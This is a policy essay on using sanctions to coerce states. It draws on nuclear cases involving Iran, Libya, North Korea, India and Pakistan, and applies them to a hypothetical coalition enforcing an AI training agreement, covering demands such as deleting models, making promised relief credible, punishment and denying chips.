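The strikes of June 2025 stopped Iran's enrichment. The United States has for now obtained by force the halt that Iran wouldn't promise to make permanent, but it hasn't obtained the uranium. Before the strikes Iran had an estimated 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors haven't been able to verify what remains. In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran probably stores some of it. Bombing stopped production at large, fixed plants but didn't resolve what happened to a stockpile that Iran can move by truck, and model weights are far easier to move than uranium.

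### Did the size of the demand decide the outcome?

| Case | What the sender asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Stop making plutonium | Accepted, lasted eight years |
| Iran, 2003 and 2004 | Suspend enrichment | Accepted, but both deals soon collapsed |
| Iran, 2005 | End enrichment for good | Refused |
| Iran, 2013 | Stop expanding and dilute or convert part of the stock | Accepted, lasted until the 2015 agreement |
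| Iran, 2015 | Remove two-thirds of the centrifuges and 97% of the stock | Accepted, lasted until after the US withdrawal |
| Iran, February 2026 | Dismantle three sites and surrender the stock | Refused |
| Iran, April 2026 | No enrichment for 20 years | Refused, with a counter-offer of up to five |
| Iran, June 2026 | Keep the status quo for now | Accepted, but no final deal followed |
| Iran, October 2026 | Make a "meaningful" cut in capacity | Refused |

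The pattern mostly fits George's ranking. Both governments accepted short or open-ended freezes, and Iran refused every demand to end enrichment permanently. But Iran accepted a deep cut in 2015 and refused to consider a vaguer one in 2026, so the size of the demand can't be the whole explanation. In 2015 it could expect broad sanctions relief and recognition of its right to enrich. By October 2026 the United States had twice attacked it after starting talks, and Iran had fewer working centrifuges to trade.

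The timing of a demand only partly explains whether a state complies. Iran refused to give up enrichment when the Europeans wanted it to in 2005, even though its programme was still small. The delay did affect the terms, because the 2015 agreement let Iran run more centrifuges than it had proposed in 2005 as a starting number.

The effect of force is harder to judge. Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years only after the strikes of 2025, which could mean that the strikes frightened it into asking for less. But the strikes also left its plants in ruins, so they may have made a pause easier to obtain simply by destroying most of what Iran would have given up.

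George and Simons warn that explaining a failure by saying the threat must have been too weak is circular without evidence of how each side made its decision. The size of a demand is a better explanation in one respect, because anyone can read it in advance. But the threats, deadlines and rewards also changed between episodes, and nine rows from two countries are too few to separate their effects. The record does show that neither country has ever dismantled its whole ability to make bomb material, though both have stopped using part of it for years at a time.

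### What to demand over a finished AI model

Once a target has finished an AI model, a coalition could choose among at least six demands. No such dispute has happened, so we can only rank the demands by reasoning about what the target would lose under each.

| Demand | What the target gives up | Kind of threat | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successor run | A future model | Deterrent | The existing model |
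| No release of the weights | The chance to spread its model widely | Deterrent, if it hasn't released them | The target's own use |
| Limits on use | Some services or military uses | Deterrent for new uses, compellent for current ones | Secret use |
| Monitored storage of the weights | All use of the model while storage lasts | Compellent | A hidden copy, or seizure of the stored one |
| Surrender of chips | Computing power for every purpose | Compellent | The weights, on whatever chips it keeps |
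| Deletion | The model, permanently | Compellent | A hidden copy and the engineers' knowledge |

A coalition that fails to deter a training run can still demand that the developer not release the model or train a successor. These demands keep most of the advantages of deterrence. Demanding deletion after every finished run gives up those advantages unnecessarily.

The order would change with the target. A government that wants a military advantage loses almost nothing by promising to keep its weights secret, but a company that attracts customers by publishing its models would lose a lot. A government might also rather delete a year-old model than surrender its chips, which it could use to train a better one.

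Even the mildest demand needs careful wording. In 2003, Iran kept making centrifuge parts while it was supposed to have suspended enrichment. Similarly, a developer that had promised not to train a successor model could collect data, build a larger data centre and train small test models, then finish the successor within weeks after the deal collapsed.

Unlike North Korea's freeze, a freeze on training would also weaken over time, because training methods keep improving while unused reactors decay. If training became six times as efficient each year, a state that kept its runs below 10²⁴ FLOP could, after two years, train a model that would originally have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

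Storing an AI model under inspection would give much less warning than storing fuel rods did in North Korea. After expelling the inspectors, North Korea needed months to extract plutonium from the stored rods. A government that seized a stored copy of a trillion-weight model could duplicate it in minutes. The two sides could slow it down by encrypting the stored copy and splitting the key, so that neither could open it alone. This would work only if the target had no other copy, which inspectors can't prove. Storage would therefore be more reliable if the coalition also limited the chips available to run the model.

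### The American order of June 2026

Governments have some experience of suspending access to a finished model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic complied but said that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product that served hundreds of millions of people.

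The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

The order fits the table's row on limits on use. It was compellent, because the models were already in service, but Anthropic could comply without deleting anything. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could bring the models back almost as soon as the government relented, and it lost a few weeks of business rather than the models themselves.

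The case is weak evidence of whether a foreign state would do the same. Anthropic is subject to American law and could not realistically have defied the order and kept operating normally. It could also expect the government to relent once the company had addressed the concern, and it chose to cooperate instead of going to court. A government facing a foreign coalition has no higher authority to obey, and may suspect that the coalition wants to keep it behind in AI.

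The order's restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because the company couldn't apply it more narrowly, so a demand that looks modest on paper may require much more in practice. Politicians in Europe also treated the episode as a reason to reduce their countries' dependence on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on it "can be unplugged overnight". If a coalition often suspends access to models, more countries may decide to train their own, which would give the coalition more potential violators to deter.

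### Starting small or starting high

A coalition could demand a freeze first and ask for more later. Levy describes how Hitler made limited demands in the 1930s, each small enough to weaken the other side's will to resist, and sometimes gave an assurance that a demand was his last. Governments know this history, so a target may treat a demand for a freeze as the first of several. The coalition avoids that suspicion if it demands deletion first and then settles for a freeze, but this makes the target more determined to resist at the start, and backing down later can make the coalition look weak.

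Alternatively, the coalition could promise never to demand deletion as long as the target observes the freeze. In the numerical example, a target that believed the promise would no longer fear later demands and would lose only 25 from the freeze, much less than the 48 it would save by complying. But a state that expected such a promise before it built the model would end up 31 ahead instead of 16. To deter it, the coalition would need permanent penalties almost twice as large.

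## Convincing the target that sanctions will end if it complies

Whatever a coalition demands, the target has to believe that complying will end the sanctions. In the earlier numerical example, the target gave in only if (*p* − *q*) × *S* was larger than everything it would lose by complying, where *p* was the chance of sanctions if it refused, *q* was the chance of sanctions even if it complied, and *S* was the harm they would do. A sender that wants to make compliance more likely usually tries to raise *p* or *S*. Pauly argues that these efforts often raise *q* too. He calls this the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of relief less believable.

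Suppose a sender has only threatened sanctions, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.2, so a target facing harm of 120 can expect to avoid 48 by complying. To look more determined, the sender's legislature passes a law that imposes the sanctions automatically and lets only the legislature lift them. The target now puts *p* at 0.9, but it also raises *q* to 0.6 because it doubts that the legislators will ever vote for relief. Complying now avoids only 36, so the target has less reason to comply even though it finds the threat more believable.

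### Why a sender might punish a target that complied

Some senders are insincere and may keep sanctions in place after the target complies, even though lifting them would save the sender money. They may be using the demand as cover for a war they have already decided on, or they may want to weaken a rival whatever it does.

Pauly is more interested in senders that sincerely promise to lift sanctions but fail to lift them. Senders often attach the same sanctions to several demands, so a target that meets one demand is still sanctioned over the others. South Africa under P. W. Botha was in this position. The remedy is to attach a separate sanction to each demand and lift it when the target meets that demand.

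A sender also needs partners, such as allies who close loopholes and legislators who vote for the measures. Each partner makes the sanctions harsher, but may want different concessions from the target and may be able to keep punishing it alone. Pauly uses the term "spoilers" for partners who would reject a deal that satisfies the sender. The sender can buy them off, limit their powers or keep them out of the talks.

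A concession can also prompt the sender to demand more, because a government that admits to a secret programme shows how much it was hiding. If the sender first shows the target what it already knows, the target has less to fear from admitting to the programme.

A target can have reason to comply even if it isn't certain that sanctions will end, and the more harm the sanctions do, the more risk it will accept that they continue. The target that gave up its capability in the earlier example could accept up to about a 46% chance that sanctions would continue. If the sanctions did twice as much harm, it could accept up to about a 73% chance.

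### An experiment on power and restraint

Cebul and colleagues argue that a target resists a powerful sender because it expects more demands whether or not it complies. This is a simpler explanation than Sechser's, in which the target resists to look tough. Cebul and colleagues think a strong sender can compensate with a reputation for restraint, built on a record of keeping its bargains and not asking for more. This should make its promises more believable without weakening its threats.

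They tested these ideas in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. If Washington refused, China would harass American forces nearby. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was stronger in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

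Participants acted as policy advisers. They rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to pressure American forces if Washington refused, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington gave in. They then chose, on a four-point scale, how firmly to resist.

| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
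| China has a record of restraint | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

The record of restraint made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Greater power reduced belief in the promise, as predicted, but increased belief in the threat by about twice as much, so on balance it still helped China. Restraint appears to have reduced resistance more than power did, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

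The median participant thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable. If nobody doubts a sender's threat already, more power might only make its promises less believable. The participants were also ordinary citizens deciding about small islands that another country administers. A government that has to give up its own weapon or AI model has much more to lose from a broken promise.

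### Libya, 1998 to 2011

Muammar Qaddafi, who ruled Libya from 1969, began seeking nuclear weapons in 1970 but never built one. In 1988 Libyan agents bombed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 to make Libya hand over two suspects, and the United States already had sanctions of its own. Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us* (2025), concludes that Washington wanted Qaddafi gone, which no assurance could have made him accept, so the risk of broken promises was not yet the main obstacle.

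In August 1998 the United States and Britain separated the two disputes by offering to end the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the suspects for trial. The American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya handed the men over the following April, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Washington could now drop its aim of removing Qaddafi, and secret talks on weapons began in May 1999.

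But Qaddafi kept buying equipment. He took American threats more seriously after the attacks of September 11, 2001, yet around the end of that year Libya paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

In early 2003 Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to resolve the weapons issue. Talks began in March, just before the invasion of Iraq, and Qaddafi suspected a trap. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister. The American and British negotiators kept the talks secret from anyone who might have wrecked them, including the Israeli government and John Bolton, a hawkish official at the State Department.

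That October, American and British agents intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the negotiators told the Libyans about it privately. Within two weeks, Libya let in a team of inspectors. In November the negotiators presented a recording of Khan discussing the programme with the Libyan official who ran it. During a second inspection in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over designs for a warhead. Seif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that America and Britain weren't looking for an excuse to attack.

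Days after that inspection, American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Qaddafi hesitated. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised him a positive response in a half-hour phone call. On December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear programme and its chemical weapons.

The United States and Britain did provide relief. By mid-2006, the United States had lifted most of its sanctions on Libya, restored full diplomatic relations and removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. That June, Britain and Libya also promised in writing not to use force against each other.

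In 2011 Qaddafi tried to crush an uprising. The United States, Britain and other NATO members bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. Judging by American officials' later accounts, the bargain of 2003 barely came up when they debated how to prevent a massacre. A sender may make a promise sincerely and still break it years later while focused on something else, so a target can't rule out this kind of failure by judging the sender's sincerity. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

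### What Iran got for its concessions

Iran still accepted the 2015 nuclear agreement, less than four years after Qaddafi's death. Pauly gives much of the credit to American efforts to reassure Iran. The United States had been adding sanctions since 1979 over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as nuclear work, so the negotiators had to decide which ones counted as nuclear. The deal let Iran sell oil freely again, released its central bank's foreign assets and reconnected the bank to SWIFT, the messaging system behind most international payments. Its annexes named the people and firms that would benefit. The deal also ruled out reimposing the same sanctions on other grounds, such as terrorism.

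President Obama had no hope of getting Congress to repeal the sanctions laws on Iran, so he suspended the sanctions with waivers that he had to keep renewing. He did get a law that limited how long Congress had to reject the deal, and opponents would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that a later president could cancel the agreement with "the stroke of a pen".

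Israel was another possible spoiler, since it might have bombed Iran's nuclear sites whatever Iran agreed to. The administration refused to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that an Israeli strike would have needed. At one point it sent a senior official to Israel every week, because an attack during a visit would have been embarrassing.

Iran's economy grew by 13.4% in 2016, largely because of oil and gas, but many foreign firms stayed away. Banks remembered the billions of dollars in fines the United States had collected from institutions that broke its sanctions. The United States also kept its sanctions on the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces with extensive business interests. To frighten firms away from even legal trade, American officials had encouraged the belief that the Guard was involved in almost everything in Iran. They couldn't easily undo that belief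 when they wanted the firms to return. Richard Nephew, who had helped design the sanctions, came to doubt that the tactic had been worth it.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and reimposed sanctions. Obama's negotiators had expected the other parties to protect Iran from such a move, since a state that broke the deal alone would be isolated. The other parties objected, but the United States threatened to penalize any foreign firm that kept trading with Iran, and Iran's oil exports collapsed.

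Rosenberg and Tama (2019) argue in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* that the reversal also made American promises to other countries less credible. They note that the US Treasury removed 52 people and organizations from its sanctions lists in 2018, down from 388 the year before.

When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement in 2021, Iran asked for a written commitment that no future American government would abandon it. American negotiators said no democracy could give one. Nephew thought officials were at least learning to aim sanctions at specific conduct instead of whole countries, which would make them easier to lift. Miller, writing for CNAS, recommends consulting Congress more closely and using government export guarantees to bring firms back quickly. He also suggests lifting some non-nuclear sanctions in return for nuclear limits, which would give the target more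 but leave less pressure for the other demands.

### Whether pressure mattered more

A rival view holds that targets give in when the threat becomes frightening enough, and that assurance is secondary. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced its decision five days after Saddam's capture. This is weak evidence, because Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its programme by then. The invasion of Iraq is a more plausible cause. Seif al-Islam contacted the British as the war approached, and Pauly accepts that the war made Qaddafi more willing to take a risk.

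Telling Libya about the intercepted ship may also have put pressure on Qaddafi. It showed him that foreign spies had penetrated his main supplier, which made the programme less likely to succeed and so less valuable to keep. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that he wanted the incident to give the Libyans a greater incentive to disarm.

Iran's behaviour in 2003 fits the rival view better. After the United States invaded Iraq, Iran suspended enrichment and secretly halted its plan to build and test a bomb, although nobody had made much effort to reassure it. Pauly concedes that his theory fails this test, but notes that Iran continued some of the research in forms it could more easily deny.

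The years after 2018 fit Pauly's theory better. Iran had negotiated the 2015 agreement when its oil exports were down to slightly more than a million barrels a day. Under the renewed sanctions they fell below half a million in 2020, yet Iran expanded its enrichment instead of conceding. It is hard to say how much of the difference in Iran's response was due to the broken promise, because the United States was now making twelve demands, covering far more than nuclear work, and Iran could hope that the next president would ask for less.

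Success rates don't settle the question either. Pauly counts 15 successes in 21 attempts (71%) to compel states to limit their nuclear programmes, far above the 14% success rate in Miller's book. But he includes threats of force and counts any nuclear concession, even a temporary one, as a success.

The formula suggests that pressure and assurance depend on each other, because it multiplies (*p* − *q*) by *S*. The target has no reason to comply if a severe embargo will never end, and it has little reason to comply if the sanctions are trivial, even if it fully trusts the promise to lift them.

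### Tools for making relief believable

*Making Coercion Work Against Russia* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2022) describes a basic imbalance in many deals. If Russia pulled its troops out of Ukraine, it would give up positions and supply lines that it couldn't quickly regain. Western governments could lift some sanctions with a statement, but they could reimpose them just as easily, and they couldn't order private companies to return to Russia.

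Staged relief reduces this imbalance by letting each side give up a little at a time. Under Iran's interim deal of 2013, the United States and its partners released frozen money in instalments that reached $7 billion by November 2014, in exchange for limits that Iran could have reversed. If either side had cheated, the other would have lost only part of what it could offer. But a target can't delete an AI model in stages, because one remaining complete copy is as useful as ten.

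Relief written into law should survive a change of president better than a waiver, although a later legislature can still repeal it. The main difficulty is getting the votes. In 2017 the US Congress instead passed a law limiting the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. The law made the sanctions look more durable, but gave Russia less reason to expect relief.

With escrow, the sender hands the money to a third party before the target complies. This protects the target only if the third party can refuse when the sender asks it to withhold the money. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue from South Korean banks in exchange for five detained Americans. The money went to Qatar, which was to supervise how Iran used it, and Iran freed the Americans in September. The next month Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States persuaded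 Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

Snapback mainly reassures the sender. Under the 2015 agreement, any of the other parties could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore couldn't block their return, which made it safer for Western governments to grant relief.

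For Iran, this meant that a single hostile government could bring the sanctions back even if Iran had complied. Suppose that without snapback the target sees a 30% chance of sanctions returning if it cheats and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Snapback raises these chances to 90% and 25%. If the sanctions would do 120 units of harm, the expected harm from cheating rises from 36 to 108, as the sender intended, but that from complying also rises, from 6 to 30. The target may still accept snapback, because without it the sender might not offer relief at all.

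Some targets can quickly reverse their compliance if the coalition breaks its side of the deal, as Iran could with the centrifuges it had put into storage. A government that had deleted every copy of a model could not. The two sides could preserve that option by storing an encrypted copy under joint control, but then the danger that worried the coalition would remain.

Third-party certification could make snapback less threatening. If sanctions returned only after neutral inspectors reported a violation, no single government could restore them on a pretext. But certification can't stop a sender from leaving a deal. Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits.

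| Tool | Main weakness | Possible use after a forbidden training run |
|---|---|---|
| Relief in stages | Some concessions can't be divided | Resume trade step by step as the target surrenders chips |
| Relief in law | Hard to pass, and a later legislature can repeal it | Set an end date that only a new vote can extend |
| Escrow | The sender may put pressure on the third party | Place frozen money with a country outside the coalition |
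| Snapback | One hostile government may restore sanctions unfairly | Suspend export bans, which return if the target starts another run |
| Third-party certification | The sender can ignore the finding | Let an inspectors' report trigger relief automatically |

### Relief for a deletion that nobody can verify

All of these tools work best when outsiders can tell whether the target has complied. For example, if sanctions relief depends on deleting an AI model, the target government can show it has earned relief only if it can prove the deletion.

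In the earlier example, a coalition's estimate of the chance that a hidden copy existed fell only from 50% to 44% after its spies failed to find one. If the spies had the same one in five chance of finding any hidden copy each year and kept finding nothing, the estimate would fall to 25% after five years and just under 10% after ten. A coalition that insisted on being 90% sure that no copy existed before lifting its sanctions would therefore keep an honest government waiting for a decade. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and a government that foresaw the delay would have little reason to delete the model.

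Showing the target what the coalition already knows could also backfire. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly finds that Libya tended to admit only what the Americans and British had shown they knew. The Americans and British could accept this because their spies had penetrated the smuggling network, and a centrifuge plant is hard to hide. But if a coalition tells a government which copies of an AI model it has found, the government learns that the others are still hidden, and it needs only one copy to keep the model.

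The coalition could instead link most of the relief to steps that inspectors can check. It might restore ordinary trade as the government opens its data centres, surrenders chips and wipes the machines known to hold the model. It could keep its ban on selling advanced chips for longer, to limit the use of any hidden copy. The government could then be reasonably sure that taking these steps would restore ordinary trade, but the coalition would have to restore it even though the model might still exist.

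## Sanctions that punish, contain or uphold a rule when reversal is out of reach

Sometimes promising to lift sanctions cannot undo a violation, because the developer has already published the weights, or because the target values the model more than anything the coalition could offer or take away. The coalition can still use sanctions to punish the violator, to limit what it does next, or to show other states that the rule still applies. These aims call for different measures. If the coalition judges every sanction by whether the model disappears, it will count some useful ones as failures.

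### Coercing, constraining and signalling

The political scientist Francesco Giumelli sorts sanctions by how the sender expects them to work. Coercive sanctions try to change the target's mind. Constraining sanctions make the forbidden activity harder or more expensive, whether or not the target changes its mind. Signaling sanctions express disapproval to the target or to onlookers. In *New Analytical Categories for Assessing EU Sanctions*, Giumelli applied this division to European Union measures against Belarus, Zimbabwe and Uzbekistan. After a forbidden training run, a demand for deletion would coerce, a cut in chip supplies would constrain, and a public expulsion from joint research would signal.

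The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, used the same division to rate UN sanctions aimed at particular people, groups or industries. Its database covers 23 sanctions regimes from 1991 to 2014, split into 63 episodes, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute.

For each purpose, the researchers scored the outcome from 1 to 5 and the UN sanctions' contribution to it from 0 to 5. Under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019), sanctions counted as effective only if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. If a rebel group met every UN demand because it had lost a war, the sanctions would therefore count as ineffective.

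The table compares the preliminary results in the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) with the later results in Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*

| Purpose | What earns an outcome score of 4 | Effective, 2012 results | Effective, later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | The target meets most of the UN's demands | 13% | 10% |
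| Constrain | The target's costs rise and it makes minor changes of strategy | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | The sanctions state a norm and strongly stigmatize the target | 43% | 27% |

Constraining sanctions look almost three times as effective as coercive ones, but they are judged by an easier standard. Sanctions can score 4 for constraint even if the target continues the forbidden activity at a higher cost. The signalling score measures how clearly the sanctions stated a norm and how far they stigmatized the target, so the 27% is not a success rate for deterring other states.

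The rates also depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. The consortium found that every episode sent a signal about some norm, so the rates cover all episodes. That means there were about 24 successes in 2012 (43% of 56 episodes) but only about 17 after the database had grown (27% of 63). The drop suggests that the researchers changed how they rated or divided some episodes.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate the effect of sanctions from that of other influences. According to the United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), UN sanctions coincided with diplomacy 97% of the time, with other governments' sanctions 90% of the time and with the threat or use of force 62% of the time. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has more sanctions in place than ever* (2016) quotes the Oxford scholar Adam Roberts, who sees very few cases where sanctions definitely succeeded, except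 sometimes in combination with other factors. Nearly 60% of the UN sanctions cases mainly concerned armed conflict, so they are a weak guide to how a rich state with its own AI industry would respond.

### Making the violator pay

Punishment only partly fits this division. *International Sanctions as International Punishment* (Nossal, 1989) argues that scholars who ask why governments keep using sanctions that "don't work" have overlooked punishment. Governments may punish to compel the wrongdoer to stop or to prevent further wrongs, but they may also want retribution, meaning harm in return for harm. Retribution is only a response to what the target has already done, so it succeeds as soon as the target suffers.

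Nossal's main case is the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter restricted sales of grain and technology and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Nossal finds little sign that American officials expected these measures to make Soviet troops leave. He also doubts that Carter was trying to deter other countries, because Carter had responded inconsistently that year when Vietnam invaded Cambodia, China invaded Vietnam and Tanzania invaded Uganda.

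Officials said they wanted to deter further Soviet aggression, but by mid-January they were relying mainly on a threat to defend the Persian Gulf by force. Nossal therefore puts more weight on the many statements about making the Soviets pay, such as Carter's "The Soviet Union must pay a concrete price for their aggression".

Such statements are ambiguous, since a president trying to deter the next invasion would also say that the invader must be punished. Nossal's standard of success is also very low, because any harm to the target meets it, however much the sender loses. It can therefore explain why governments impose sanctions, but it can't show whether they should.

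Thomas Hobbes held that only a public authority can punish, and that harm from anyone else is merely hostility. Nossal discusses this view and relaxes the requirement for relations between states. An AI agreement would partly meet the requirement, because its members would have accepted the penalties in advance. A state that had never joined could still regard the same penalties as an attack.

Punishment also loses authority when it depends on who broke the rule. Nossal compares Western reactions to the downing of two airliners. After a Soviet fighter shot one down in 1983, killing 269 people, many Western leaders called it murder and favored sanctions. After an American cruiser shot down the other in 1988, killing 290, most treated it as a tragic accident. A coalition that punished a rival's forbidden training run but excused an ally's would show that the rule applied only to rivals.

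### Carrying out a threat that has already failed

In an earlier example, an embargo cost the coalition 30 but had an expected benefit of only 10, because it was so unlikely to get the model deleted.

Now suppose five other governments are considering forbidden runs, each of which would do 100 in damage to the coalition. If punishing the violator makes each government 5 percentage points less likely to go ahead, the embargo brings a further benefit of 25. That raises the total benefit to 35, so the embargo is worth its cost. With only one such government, the total would be 15, which is less than the cost.

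This is a problem for AI agreements because few states can train the largest models. A coalition may have only two or three governments to influence, and one of them is the violator, which may be planning a larger training run.

Even if punishment benefits the coalition as a whole, each member prefers the others to bear the cost. Automatic sanctions are meant to solve this problem. A law or treaty requires the penalty once a violation is established, so leaders don't have to decide when they are most tempted to keep trading.

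### India and Pakistan in 1998

The United States had such a law when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The law, named after Senator John Glenn and strengthened in 1994, required sanctions on any state that set off a nuclear device, except the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The president could delay the sanctions briefly but not waive them.

The prospect of sanctions may have restrained India in December 1995, when American officials noticed preparations for a nuclear test and warned against it, and Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao held off. *Averting Catastrophe* (Kittrie, 2007) lists India among the countries where sanctions, or the prospect of them, slowed nuclear weapons programmes.

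In March 1998, a new Indian government took office under Atal Bihari Vajpayee that was far more committed to nuclear weapons than its predecessor. India tested on May 11 and 13, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on May 13. He offered Pakistan aid if it didn't test, but Pakistan tested on May 28 and 30 and received the same penalties.

The law ended most American aid and all arms sales, and barred American banks from lending to either government. It also required the United States to oppose most loans to the two countries from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Pakistan suffered much more than India because it depended heavily on foreign loans. Washington soon began to loosen the sanctions.

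| Date | What changed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | Congress exempted credit for food exports | American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan |
| October and November 1998 | Congress allowed one-year waivers, and Clinton waived part of the sanctions | Both countries had promised no more tests, and Pakistan was close to default |
| October 1999 | Congress made the waiver power permanent, and Clinton eased the sanctions further, mainly for India | Washington wanted better relations with India, while Pakistan's army had just seized power |
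| September 2001 | President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions over the tests | The United States wanted help after the attacks of September 11 |

The law made the sanctions start automatically but couldn't make them last. Deterrence depends on both how likely sanctions are and how long they last. In the earlier example, a 60% chance of sanctions that do 120 of harm gave an expected loss of 72, enough to deter a state that would gain 60 by building. If those sanctions do 3 of harm a month, they must last 40 months to reach 120, which is about how long the last sanctions over the 1998 tests remained in force.

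If the sanctions are certain but the sender waives half of them after six months, the harm over the same period is 69, which deters almost as well as the 60% chance of the full amount. But if a later violator expects the sender to waive the other half after a year, it expects to lose only 27 and goes ahead with the violation. Automatic sanctions can therefore make up for some leniency, but not if other states learn to expect a quick waiver.

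Kittrie thinks they did learn something of this kind. In his view, the world's weak response to the tests badly damaged the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though neither country belonged to the treaty. As evidence, he notes that the Security Council failed to respond in 2003, when North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, the Council imposed weaker sanctions than it had over some lesser threats.

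The order of events fits his argument, but North Korea had begun its nuclear programme long before 1998, so the waivers could have made it more willing to test but couldn't have made it start. Other governments could also see that Washington had particular reasons to forgive India, a large democracy and growing market, and Pakistan, which borders Afghanistan. A state with less to offer had little reason to expect the same treatment. In 2008 the United States went further and approved civilian nuclear trade with India, which suggested that a sufficiently important country could wait out the penalties and be accepted without giving up its nuclear weapons.

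### Slowing the next model

A coalition that can't get a finished model deleted may still be able to delay its successor by denying the violator chips, which doesn't require the violator's agreement. The political scientist Tyler Kustra points out that a sender may do best to impose constraining sanctions without warning, since a demand gives the target more time to continue what it is doing. A warning would also give the target time to stockpile chips.

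Research on civil wars gives some support for denying the means of a forbidden activity instead of causing general economic harm. Peksen (2022), in *International Sanctions against Violent Actors*, describes a study of African civil wars between 1989 and 2005, which found that arms embargoes reduced battlefield deaths while economic sanctions intensified the fighting. A rebel army short of ammunition is only loosely comparable to a developer short of chips, but either shortage limits what the target can do, however determined it is.

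The United States already restricts China's access to chips, though not in response to a breach of any AI agreement. AsiaOne reported in November that the controls now extend to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

Suppose a developer that relies on rented chips releases a major model every six months. If losing access to those chips doubled the gap to a year, the developer would release two major models in two years instead of four.

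The length of the delay depends on how quickly training methods improve. A developer that has lost half its chips can match its original plan once methods are twice as efficient. If it keeps up with the best methods and trains for the same length of time as before, then

*delay in years = ln(chips before ÷ chips after) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)*

| Chips the developer has left | Delay if efficiency rises 6 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
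|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 months | 8 months | 21 months |
| One tenth | 15 months | 25 months | 68 months |
| One hundredth | 31 months | 50 months | 136 months |

If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, taking half of a developer's chips would gain the coalition less than half a year, and taking 99% would gain it only about two and a half years. Denying a developer a moderate share of its chips is therefore most useful to a coalition that has a plan for the extra months, such as strengthening its cyber defenses. A longer delay would require very deep cuts, slower progress in training methods, or both.

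Other suppliers could shorten the delay. Peksen notes that sanctioned governments usually find third parties willing to trade with them. Anderson and colleagues report that Iran sold more oil to China in 2022 than in 2017, when American oil sanctions were not in force. Advanced chips are easier to control than oil because far fewer producers make them, but a few truckloads of smuggled chips would be enough to supply a large training run.

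### Penalties that never end and penalties that fade

Permanent sanctions give the target no reason to comply, so they could eliminate any remaining chance of a deletion, or of a freeze instead.

A coalition can avoid this by making only part of the penalty permanent. In the one earlier case where the target gave up a finished capability, complying cost it 65 and spared it 96 in expected sanctions. If a quarter of the sanctions became permanent, complying would spare it 72 and it would still give in. If half became permanent, complying would spare it only 48 and it would refuse.

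Chip denial could also drive the violator to build its own chip industry. After the UN arms embargo of 1977, South Africa expanded its weapons industry and was exporting arms by the 1980s. Once a state replaces foreign chips, the coalition can no longer threaten to cut them off, which it might have needed to do later. The coalition can reply that a government willing to defy an AI agreement would probably want its own chips anyway, and that any country except China would need many years to catch up.

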